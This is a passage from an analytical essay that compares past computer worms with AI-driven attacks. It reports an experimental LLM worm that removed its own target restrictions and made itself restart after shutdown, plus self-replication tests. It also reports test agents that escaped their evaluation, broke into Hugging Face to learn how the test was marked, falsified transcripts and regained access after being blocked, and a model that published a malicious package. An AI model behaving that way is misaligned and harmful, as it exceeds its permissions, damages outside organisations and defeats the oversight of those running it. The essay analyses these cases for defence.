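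GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, also began waiting three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. ChainDrop infected over 400 packages in four hours, so three days would probably have been long enough for researchers to find the infected versions. Waiting works only if somebody examines new packages in the meantime, which several security firms do routinely.

In late July, GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) that npm would scan every new package before anyone could install it, and that the scan would usually take about five minutes. OpenSourceMalware welcomed the change in *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* but doubted it would achieve much, because GitHub's existing technology was letting hundreds of malicious packages a day stay published. ChainDrop appeared a week after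 the announcement, and it is unclear how many packages npm was scanning by then.

The failure in September is harder to excuse. According to ThreatCluster's *Shai-Hulud npm Payload Resurfaces After 111 Days Dormancy*, four packages passed the scan on 7 September carrying exactly the same malicious file as the AntV attack in May. The security firm Aikido found them, and its researcher Charlie Eriksen wrote on the company's blog that comparing a file with a list of known malware is the easiest test a scanner can perform. npm had not replied to ITPro by the time it published *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, which quotes him. Aikido sells security products, but it is easy to check whether the scan missed an exact match.

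There is little sign so far that the reforms have made outbreaks smaller, since ChainDrop, the largest outbreak by number of package versions, came after most of the reforms. This does not prove that the reforms failed, because several were optional or only weeks old, and nobody has published figures on how many developers had adopted them. The small outbreak in September is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because the attackers may have had access to few packages.

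Trusted publishing needed another repair in October. Researchers found that an attacker could release new versions of some packages belonging to other people without stealing any credentials, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable. GitHub now cancels a new trusted-publishing arrangement if nobody successfully uses it within 48 hours.

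## Reading a worm's code, and malware without fixed code

A worm has to deliver its code to a machine before it can run there, so the owner of any infected machine had a copy to study. So did anyone who downloaded an infected npm package. Since 1988 defenders have captured these copies and reverse engineered them, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code or behaviour.

An analyst can run the worm on an isolated machine and record which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. This is quick, but it reveals only what the worm does during the test. The analyst can also translate the compiled code into a readable form and follow every branch, including those that have not run yet, such as Code Red's switch from spreading to flooding the White House website. Reading the code takes longer, but it is the only way to be reasonably sure that a worm lacks a particular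 behavior.

### What one analysis gives every victim

Most copies of a conventional worm behave alike, so an analysis of one copy applies to machines that the analyst never sees. Antivirus programs can detect the worm by a sequence of bytes that appears in it but not in ordinary software. Slammer always used the same port and never wrote to disk, so one filter and one clean-up procedure worked everywhere. Researchers could list Conficker's domain names in advance because its copies also behaved alike.

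Owners can also learn from an analysis what they don't have to repair. An owner who doesn't know what a worm did must either rebuild the machine or risk leaving damage unrepaired. Once researchers had read the Morris worm's code and found no instructions to alter files, sites no longer had to reload their disks as a precaution.

This works even when the files differ. Sophos examined thousands of different WannaCry files, and all bypassed the kill switch and failed to encrypt anything. So an analyst who understood one knew the most important facts about the rest.

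### From capture to a usable analysis

| | Morris, 1988 | Slammer, 2003 | WannaCry, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Berkeley staff find the worm at about 10 pm | the worm's release | Marcus Hutchins gets a sample after 2:30 pm |
| First usable result | about 8 hours: a sendmail patch, and advice to rename the compiler | within an hour: block one port | about half an hour: a domain to register |
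| Fuller understanding | about a day and a half: teams at Berkeley and MIT have decompiled the code | time unclear, but only 376 bytes to read | about 4 hours: the domain is confirmed as a kill switch |

The starting points differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Slammer's code was easier to analyze because it was short, with 376 bytes holding at most a couple of hundred machine instructions, but operators could see which port it used without reading the code. Hutchins also found WannaCry's domain by watching the program run. The Morris worm took longer partly because it had several ways of breaking in and the defenders had trouble reaching each other.

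Early findings can be dangerously incomplete, as sites that relied on the first sendmail patch in 1988 learned. Even a perfect analysis within an hour would have come too late to prevent most Slammer infections, though it could still have made repair faster and more reliable.

Analyzing a worm rarely helped recover lost data. Even the detailed reconstruction of Witty's outbreak could not show what the worm had overwritten, and decrypting files after WannaCry and NotPetya depended on luck or on the attackers' mistakes. When a worm steals passwords, analysts may at least be able to tell from its code which ones the owner has to replace.

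ChainDrop, the npm worm of August 2026, had already made analyzing a captured copy less useful, because the attacker could later change what the worm's trap did.

### The Toronto prototype

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experimental worm that generates a separate attack for each machine. The researchers were from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Anyone can download the model and run it on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The paper is a preprint awaiting peer review. The researchers withheld the model's name and much of the design to avoid helping attackers, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

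The researchers did much of the work in advance by writing a control program, or harness, that divides an attack into stages, records what has failed, gives the model advice suited to the situation and supplies ready-made tools for installing new copies. Within each stage, the model proposes a plan, chooses an action and revises the plan after seeing the result. The copies share any passwords they find and avoid attacking the same target.

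Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated small devices. Each trial ran for seven days without human direction. The researchers had given every machine at least one weakness, such as a published software flaw, a reused password or a careless setting.

| Stage reached | Average number of machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
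|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weakness found | 31.3 | 95 per cent | |
| Elevated access gained | 23.1 | 70 per cent | 74 per cent |
| New copy of the worm running | 20.4 | 62 per cent | 88 per cent |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 per cent. The preprint states that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats this, but that figure is the share of the 31.3 machines where the worm had found the weakness. The Hacker News (2026) gives 62 per cent for the machines the worm spread to, and iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* gives "nearly two-thirds". Both use the full network of 33.

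About 44 per cent of individual attempts to gain elevated access succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable method but made mistakes in carrying it out. If each attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, three attempts per machine would have compromised 82 per cent of the network. The worm compromised only 70 per cent in a week, so its failures were probably concentrated on a few difficult machines.

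The preprint describes the worm as running on stolen computing power, but the 15 main trials did not show it spreading from one stolen processor to the next. In those trials, the model ran on 30 graphics processors that the researchers provided outside the test network. In a separate test, they gave the worm full access to machines with graphics processors and asked it to install the model there and start a new copy. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

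### What changes for the people cleaning up

Guan and colleagues contrast the Toronto worm with earlier worms, whose spread they say defenders could interrupt by patching a fixed set of flaws. Patching was less effective than this suggests, because the Morris worm, Conficker and NotPetya could all use passwords to enter patched machines. But an analyst could find those methods by reading the code. A copy of the Toronto worm contains the tools and the goal, while the model works out how to attack each machine when the worm reaches it.

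The owner of an infected network would therefore have to find out how the worm entered each machine. If a technician removed the worm but left the weakness in place, the worm could return through the same route, or through another that the model found on its next attempt.

The copies may also stop being alike. In several runs the worm edited its own code, for example to remove an address from a list of machines it was forbidden to attack. In two runs it set up the infected machine to restart it if anyone shut it down. The researchers had not asked for this, and a clean-up procedure based on the other runs would have missed it. They did not trust the worm's own logs, so they inspected the machines from outside to confirm what it had done. Spafford's conclusions about the Morris worm depended on there being only one version, and an investigator could not safely assume that of a worm that rewrites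 itself.

An accident during the experiments showed that one missed copy can restart an outbreak. The researchers had mistakenly included a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours they shut down the copies by hand but overlooked one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They had built both the worm and the network, and an ordinary company would know much less about either. The researchers left this run out of their averages.

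An owner can still recover without understanding the worm, because a clean installation, like Maersk's after NotPetya, removes whatever the worm changed. The owner would also have to replace passwords and correct unsafe settings, or the rebuilt machine would be as easy to enter as before. Being able to read the worm's code mainly reduces the work of recovery, because the owner can tell which machines need only a restart and which files are safe to keep.

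### What defenders could still find

The Toronto worm used only weaknesses that specialists already understood. One test machine had the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, for which Microsoft had released a patch nine years earlier. Patching, better passwords and safer settings would have removed these weaknesses.

However, owners may have less time to do this. Three test machines had flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to public information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Human authors can also work quickly, and Witty appeared about a day after the flaw it exploited became public. But a worm like this, already in circulation, could begin using a new flaw without the kind of update from its author that Conficker's opponents spent months trying to block.

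The model itself is hard to hide because of its size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment at Palisade Research, an AI research group, in which one of the models took up about 119 gigabytes. Copying that over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes more than two and a half hours. The same link could carry about 30,000 copies of Slammer every second.

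The model also needs a suitable graphics processor. An infected machine without one has to send its queries to a machine that has one, and only five of the 33 machines in the test network were meant to have one. Disabling every machine that runs the model would stop the remaining copies of the worm from planning new attacks. This contradicts Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. Defenders would have to find all the machines running the model, including any outside their own network, but that may be easier than finding every infected printer and camera.

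The prototype left other traces when it contacted its copies through unusual ports, added login keys to machines and tried the same passwords in many places. It also kept notes on its targets and the passwords it had found. If an investigator captured these notes unencrypted, they could be easier to read than an older worm's compiled code, though they might be incomplete. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out any means of concealment and warn that a hostile author could add one.

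Detection rules would then have to look for behaviour instead of a known sequence of bytes. This works best when the behaviour is unusual. A language model running on an accountant's server ought to stand out, but Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Their models also copied the files in several ways, so a rule for one method would miss the others.

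### Slower than Slammer

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of the network, or roughly 16 machines. At its published doubling time of 8.5 seconds, Slammer would have grown from one machine to 16 in 34 seconds, so the Toronto prototype took more than 10,000 times as long. The prototype had to query the model hundreds of times for each target, whereas Slammer sent the same packet to every address.

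The prototype's early growth was also roughly linear, not exponential. One likely reason is that the copies shared limited computing power, enough for about ten requests at a time in each trial. A new copy added little if it had to wait for the same processors, much as a second machine infected with Slammer added nothing if it shared an internet link that was already full. A worm that kept acquiring graphics processors might spread at an increasing rate. Guan and colleagues also expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the five days.

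Five days is long enough for people to respond if they know that something is wrong. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that put the median time for an organisation to detect an intruder at ten days, which is longer than the seven-day Toronto trials. But the prototype did nothing to hide its activity, so an organisation with working monitoring would probably have noticed it in under ten days.

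The test network had no such monitoring, which is the main reason independent experts doubt the results would apply to a real company. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called it a "target-rich test environment". He thought even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's scanning and repeated attempts to break in. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, recommended the usual defences, including prompt patching and a second proof of identity at login. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at the firm TrustNet, told TechTarget that inconsistent configurations and old systems make it harder for a worm to spread through real networks than through a laboratory.

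These objections are sound, and the preprint acknowledges most of them. Every machine in the trials was vulnerable and reachable from every other. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine, infecting the same number would take about seven weeks instead of five days. Old systems could also help a worm, because they often lack patches. Nobody can say how these effects balance until someone tests such a worm on a mostly secure network with defenders watching.

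AI may also help defenders. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, quotes David Lie of the University of Toronto, who thinks the same technology can find and repair weaknesses before a worm reaches them. Lie did not work on the study, but he is at the same university and is listed in the preprint's acknowledgments for his feedback. His argument is plausible for flaws that owners can fix quickly, but less reassuring for hospitals and factories that take months to install an available patch.

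### Tests of AI self-replication

Other researchers have asked whether an AI system can copy itself to a new computer and keep running there. The answer depends heavily on what they give the system at the start.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into 86 tasks. They cover obtaining money and computers, copying a model's files out of a secure system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Five leading models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The testers used an isolated environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment companies. AISI explains that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that passing all of them would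 not prove that it can.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and no title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions a newer replication result.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports successes across several families of models in hundreds of trials. One of the models was small enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues give the success rate of a somewhat larger model in this study as 70 per cent, and note that the testers gave it direct access to the target machine. "No human intervention"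 therefore describes only what happened after the testers had provided that access.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the Fudan result as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. It finds that neither study shows a model replicating for long under realistic conditions. The two results conflict less than these ratings suggest, because copying files to an open machine is only one part of what RepliBench tests.

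The Palisade experiment added the break-in. Air and colleagues told each model which server to attack and gave it general-purpose software for running commands. The server had one easily exploited flaw, no defences, stored login details and enough graphics processing power to run the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one graphics processor, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, succeeded in 29 of 36, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own files. These counts exclude attempts in which the model refused the task. Including them lowers the success rate from 33 to 27 per cent for Qwen and from 81 to 73 per cent for Claude.

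In another demonstration, the small Qwen model copied itself through three servers in a row, in the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed only a single instruction from the researchers at the start. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every two hours, similar to Conficker's early growth. That would require a steady supply of poorly defended servers with the right processors. The researchers had provided the three servers in the demonstration, and Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

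## How well the worm record applies to autonomous AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went far beyond what the test permitted and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, and use the results to choose its next step. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability.

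Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compared the incident's importance to that of the Morris worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). The incident was not technically a worm outbreak, because OpenAI started the agents itself and the models ran on its computers instead of copying themselves to the machines they attacked. But hundreds of agents acted together with nobody directing them, and OpenAI did not know they were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

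| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reports unusual activity, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, shuts it down, adds restrictions and resumes testing |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
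| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. The number of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

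The agents were slow compared with the fastest worms. OpenAI says they took just under 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. NotPetya infected 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds. Thirteen hours is long enough for people to respond, but the attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that they reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

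### Containment and repair

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. OpenAI says that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported no lost data, but rebuilding its machines cannot make the copied data secret again.

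OpenAI had more to repair, because agents had also attacked its own research systems. It began rebuilding an entire cluster along with its database and storage. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The researchers in Toronto had also missed one copy of their experimental worm.

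Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, but this may not be the only reason the attack ended. METR found that many agents had stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, the day before the cutoff, and that all the main coordinators it identified had stopped by that morning, but it could not find out why. As with Code Red in July 2001, the defenders seem to deserve only part of the credit.

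Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the warnings that OpenAI had failed to act on. A team there had seen agents gain unauthorised internet access as early as May, and the alert of 27 June led responders to the right test. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp in early July how significant the communication between agents was. The monitoring had worked, so better detection alone would not have prevented the attack.

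### What investigators could read

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mainly from logs on an outside machine they had used. It had AI models do much of the analysis, which took hours instead of days. But it could only infer the agents' goal, which it concluded was to steal the answers to the test.

METR received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' written reasoning. It concluded from them that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was marked, not to steal the answers. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. No earlier outbreak left evidence of this kind. Investigators had all of Slammer's code, for example, but never learned why someone wrote it.

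Nobody could read all the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's summaries were deliberately misleading.

The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments, but it acknowledged that it could have missed more skilful ones. An analyst who decompiles a worm has less reason to worry about falsification, because the code on the screen is the code that the infected machine runs.

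METR had its evidence only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and agreed to share them. A company attacked by a criminal's agents would probably have what Hugging Face had, a list of actions and a guess at their purpose. METR acknowledges in an article by The Decoder that a full investigation could take weeks or months, even with a developer's help. By contrast, two groups decompiled the Morris worm in about a day and a half.

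### The package that ran on 15 outside systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, with four runs affecting the same one.

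In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

The package did not publish further packages as Shai-Hulud did, so it was not a worm. But as with Shai-Hulud, removing it did nothing about the credentials it had already collected.

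Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the incidents dated from April. People noticed the Morris worm and Slammer because they overloaded machines or networks, whereas these intrusions caused no obvious fault. Nobody knows how many similar intrusions remain undiscovered, because the known cases come mostly from developers and testers examining their own records. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a later post, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its three incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

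### Why the comparison may hold

The best argument for learning from worms is based more on the victims than on the attackers. Four conditions made recovery possible after most outbreaks. The hardware survived, so even a machine whose disk NotPetya had scrambled could run a new copy of Windows. Clean copies of the software, and usually of the data, existed somewhere the worm had not reached. Institutions outside the infected network kept working, including the hospitals that took in patients from NHS trusts and the firms that sent people to Maersk. Defenders also learned, so the next worm of the same kind spread less easily.

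None of these conditions depends on how the attacker chooses its next move, so they can help as much after an attack by AI agents as after a worm.

All four conditions held in July 2026. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, its public files were intact, and outside specialists helped both companies. The lesson also spread quickly. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped its security tests the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day.

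The July attack shows an organisation recovering after agents had got in. This makes it better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience than the history of worms they cite, which is mostly about keeping worms out.

Others have drawn similar conclusions from it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and recommends familiar precautions such as isolating systems that run other people's code and monitoring credentials. Hugging Face wants defenders to use AI too, and to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

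One weakness in the argument is that few of the attackers in the record tried to destroy what victims needed to recover. Conficker deleted the restore points on infected machines, but no worm is known to have searched systematically for a company's backups before it revealed itself. An agent with a general instruction to cause lasting damage might do so. To test whether recovery would still work, a company could run an exercise in which an agent tries to prevent restoration on a copy of the company's network and staff try to rebuild it. If staff regularly succeeded with backups they had kept disconnected, the main lesson from worms would apply to agents too.

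### Authors who held back

One objection is that worms did limited harm because their authors intended no more. Few of them had both skill and malice, as Witty's author did. If AI supplies the skill, malice alone may be enough to do serious harm, and many more people have malice than have both.

The profit motive should still restrain some attackers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs, who expects criminals to spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster. But profit does not restrain somebody who wants destruction, and Witty showed that one such person can be enough. Tracking the share of AI-assisted attacks that erase data would show whether profit or destructive intent has more influence. If that share rises as agents become cheaper, the mild payloads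 of past worms are a poor guide to future attacks.

The second part of the objection is that an agent can do harm nobody chose. Schneier asked how OpenAI's case differed from that of Morris, whose worm was also an experiment that escaped, and why nobody was charging the company under the same US computer crime law. One difference is that Morris wrote the instructions his worm followed, while nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The threat of prosecution may make a company more careful about its tests, but once a test is running, it cannot deter the agent as it might have deterred a worm's author.

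Training might provide a substitute. One of the three Anthropic models stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, which no worm could have done. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, reached the same conclusion in four runs and continued in all of them. Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Agents in the OpenAI transcripts also recognised that they were out of bounds and carried on, which is a reason to doubt that training can provide a substitute.

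Neither company's agents are known to have destroyed an outside organisation's data. They were looking for ways to pass a test, and erasing data would not have helped. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks on an isolated but realistic network, where the easiest solution destroys somebody else's data, and counting how often the agents choose that solution.

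### Adapting to the response

A second objection is that worms could not change their methods on their own. Once defenders had blocked Slammer's port, no copy could spread. Conficker adapted only because its author followed the defenders' work and responded to it, which took days. The Toronto prototype built by Guan and colleagues needs no author to adapt, because it plans a new attack for each machine.

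The July incident is an example from outside a research demonstration. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the routes that its agents had been misusing. It resumed testing on the 7th, and by the 8th agents had found another way out. OpenAI notes that these agents had been trained during the weeks when the earlier routes were open, but it does not show that the training caused the behaviour. If it did, repairing the network and reinstalling computers could not have been enough, because neither changes what the model had learned. OpenAI eventually stopped using the model and locked its files away.

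On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service. Nimda had used the back doors left by Code Red II in much the same way.

A simple model shows what matters in a contest of this kind. Suppose that defenders take *c* hours on average to close each route into a network, and that agents then take *f* hours to find another. The agents are inside for *c* hours out of every *c* + *f*, so the share of the time that they have access is

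*c* / (*c* + *f*)

A worm with fixed code and an absent author cannot find a new route once defenders have closed every route it carries, so *f* is infinite and the share of time it spends inside falls to zero. Hugging Face took roughly two days to shut the agents out, and OpenAI's agents needed about a day to find a new route after testing resumed. If both times applied to the same network, agents would be inside it two-thirds of the time. Cutting the defenders' time to two hours would reduce this to 8 per cent.

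The two figures come from different companies. The model also assumes that routes never run out, whereas in practice *f* should grow as defenders remove the easier flaws. A thief may also need only a few minutes of access. Still, under the formula, using AI in defence is the natural reply to this objection, because it can shorten *c* and, by finding flaws first, lengthen *f*.

The July evidence for that reply is mixed. An AI system that sorts security alerts first drew Hugging Face's attention to the intrusion. But when staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders benefit from openly available AI. Teruel's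 concern weighs against open models, because a developer can add safeguards to a model that it runs itself but not to copies that people have already downloaded. In this incident the attacking models were private and the defenders' model was open, but one incident cannot show whether open models generally favor defenders.

Measuring *c* and *f* would largely settle the objection, but would require repeated trials on a well-defended network, with people and AI responding as they would at work. If the agents' access shrinks with each repair, they resemble an unusually persistent worm. If they find new routes as fast as defenders close the old ones, past success in stopping worms with a filter or a patch provides little evidence about how to stop them.

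### Computing power as a limit

Unlike worms, agents also have the weakness of needing expensive processors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all. Nobody could do the same to Code Red, whose copies ran on hundreds of thousands of machines with different owners.

This was of little use to Hugging Face, which did not know whom to call. It could block the agents from its own systems, but they kept running for a week after they lost access. The power to switch off agents protects outsiders only if they can find the operator quickly and the operator is willing to act, which a criminal running a downloaded model would not be.

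Computing power would no longer limit agents if they could install themselves on stolen processors and keep running. Agents did parts of this in the Toronto and Palisade experiments, on suitable machines supplied by researchers. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves out of the test. An agent running outside a laboratory on processors that its operator neither owns nor rents would be evidence that the limit is disappearing, especially if it kept running after the operator tried to stop it. Until someone finds such an agent, defenders can reasonably treat computing power as a constraint, but they should not expect it to last.

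### The part played by luck

Luck helped limit the damage from several past outbreaks. WannaCry's code contained an unregistered domain that anyone could buy, and registering it stopped the worm's spread. A power cut in Africa preserved the server that Maersk needed to recover. If the record is good because of luck, it is weak evidence about future outbreaks, with or without AI.

Some of this luck was more dependable than it looks. Suppose a company has 100 domain controllers in different countries, and each is offline 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one is offline when a fast worm strikes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Maersk was fortunate, but a large organisation with many scattered copies will have the same luck fairly often. An agent could defeat this protection by checking which servers were offline and waiting for them to return before it struck.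 Waiting would not work against a copy that staff deliberately keep offline.

The record is also too short to show that disasters are rare. Suppose there have been ten serious worm outbreaks since 1988, and society was able to recover from all of them. If each had a one in twenty chance of being unrecoverable, the chance that all ten would be recoverable would still be about 60 per cent. Even if the chance were one in four, all ten would be recoverable about one time in 18. Anyone who finds the record reassuring therefore needs to show why the limits held, rather than rely on the number of outbreaks.

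To learn from failures, people must also notice and survive them. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. She presented this as her personal view. The four meanings of recovery would matter much less if the next serious failure were the first that nobody could reverse.

The speed of Anthropic's review is a reason to be more hopeful, since the review followed a warning that had involved relatively little harm. But OpenAI had received several warnings before July and had not understood them. Future incident reports can show which pattern is more typical if they state how long the agents had been active and whether monitoring, a victim or an accident revealed them. Luck is becoming less important if monitoring finds most cases within hours, but not if victims keep learning of intrusions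 months later from the company whose agents were responsible.

### Harms without a backup

The most serious objection concerns harms outside computers. Suppose somebody used AI to help design and release a dangerous pathogen. Early on, infections might double at regular intervals, as a worm's do, but the conditions that made recovery from worms possible would mostly be missing. Nobody can reinstall a body from a clean copy. Hospital staff could be infected like their patients, so institutions outside the outbreak would be hard to find. Defenders would still learn, but a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a filter for port 1434.

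Defences against disease, such as surveillance, protective equipment and vaccines, could save many lives and are worth having whether or not AI contributes to an outbreak, as those who favour resilience can point out. But because they reduce the number of deaths without reversing any, they are closer to the prevention that Narayanan and Kapoor praise than to the recovery that followed most worms. The worm record is also much less reassuring about harm to patients, since studies of WannaCry could not rule out some additional deaths, even though the NHS restored its computers.

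The pathogen case is therefore the best argument for the nonproliferation that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. Even imperfect prevention is worth much more when nobody can repair the harm. A limit on AI that lasted only a few years could be valuable if people used the time to build up defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody could enforce limits for long therefore does not rule out combining the two strategies.

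How much AI adds to this danger is a question for biology, and how quickly Maersk rebuilt its network has no bearing on it. Researchers could compare how far people get with harmless but equally difficult laboratory work, with and without help from current models. The larger the difference, the stronger the case for restricting the models.
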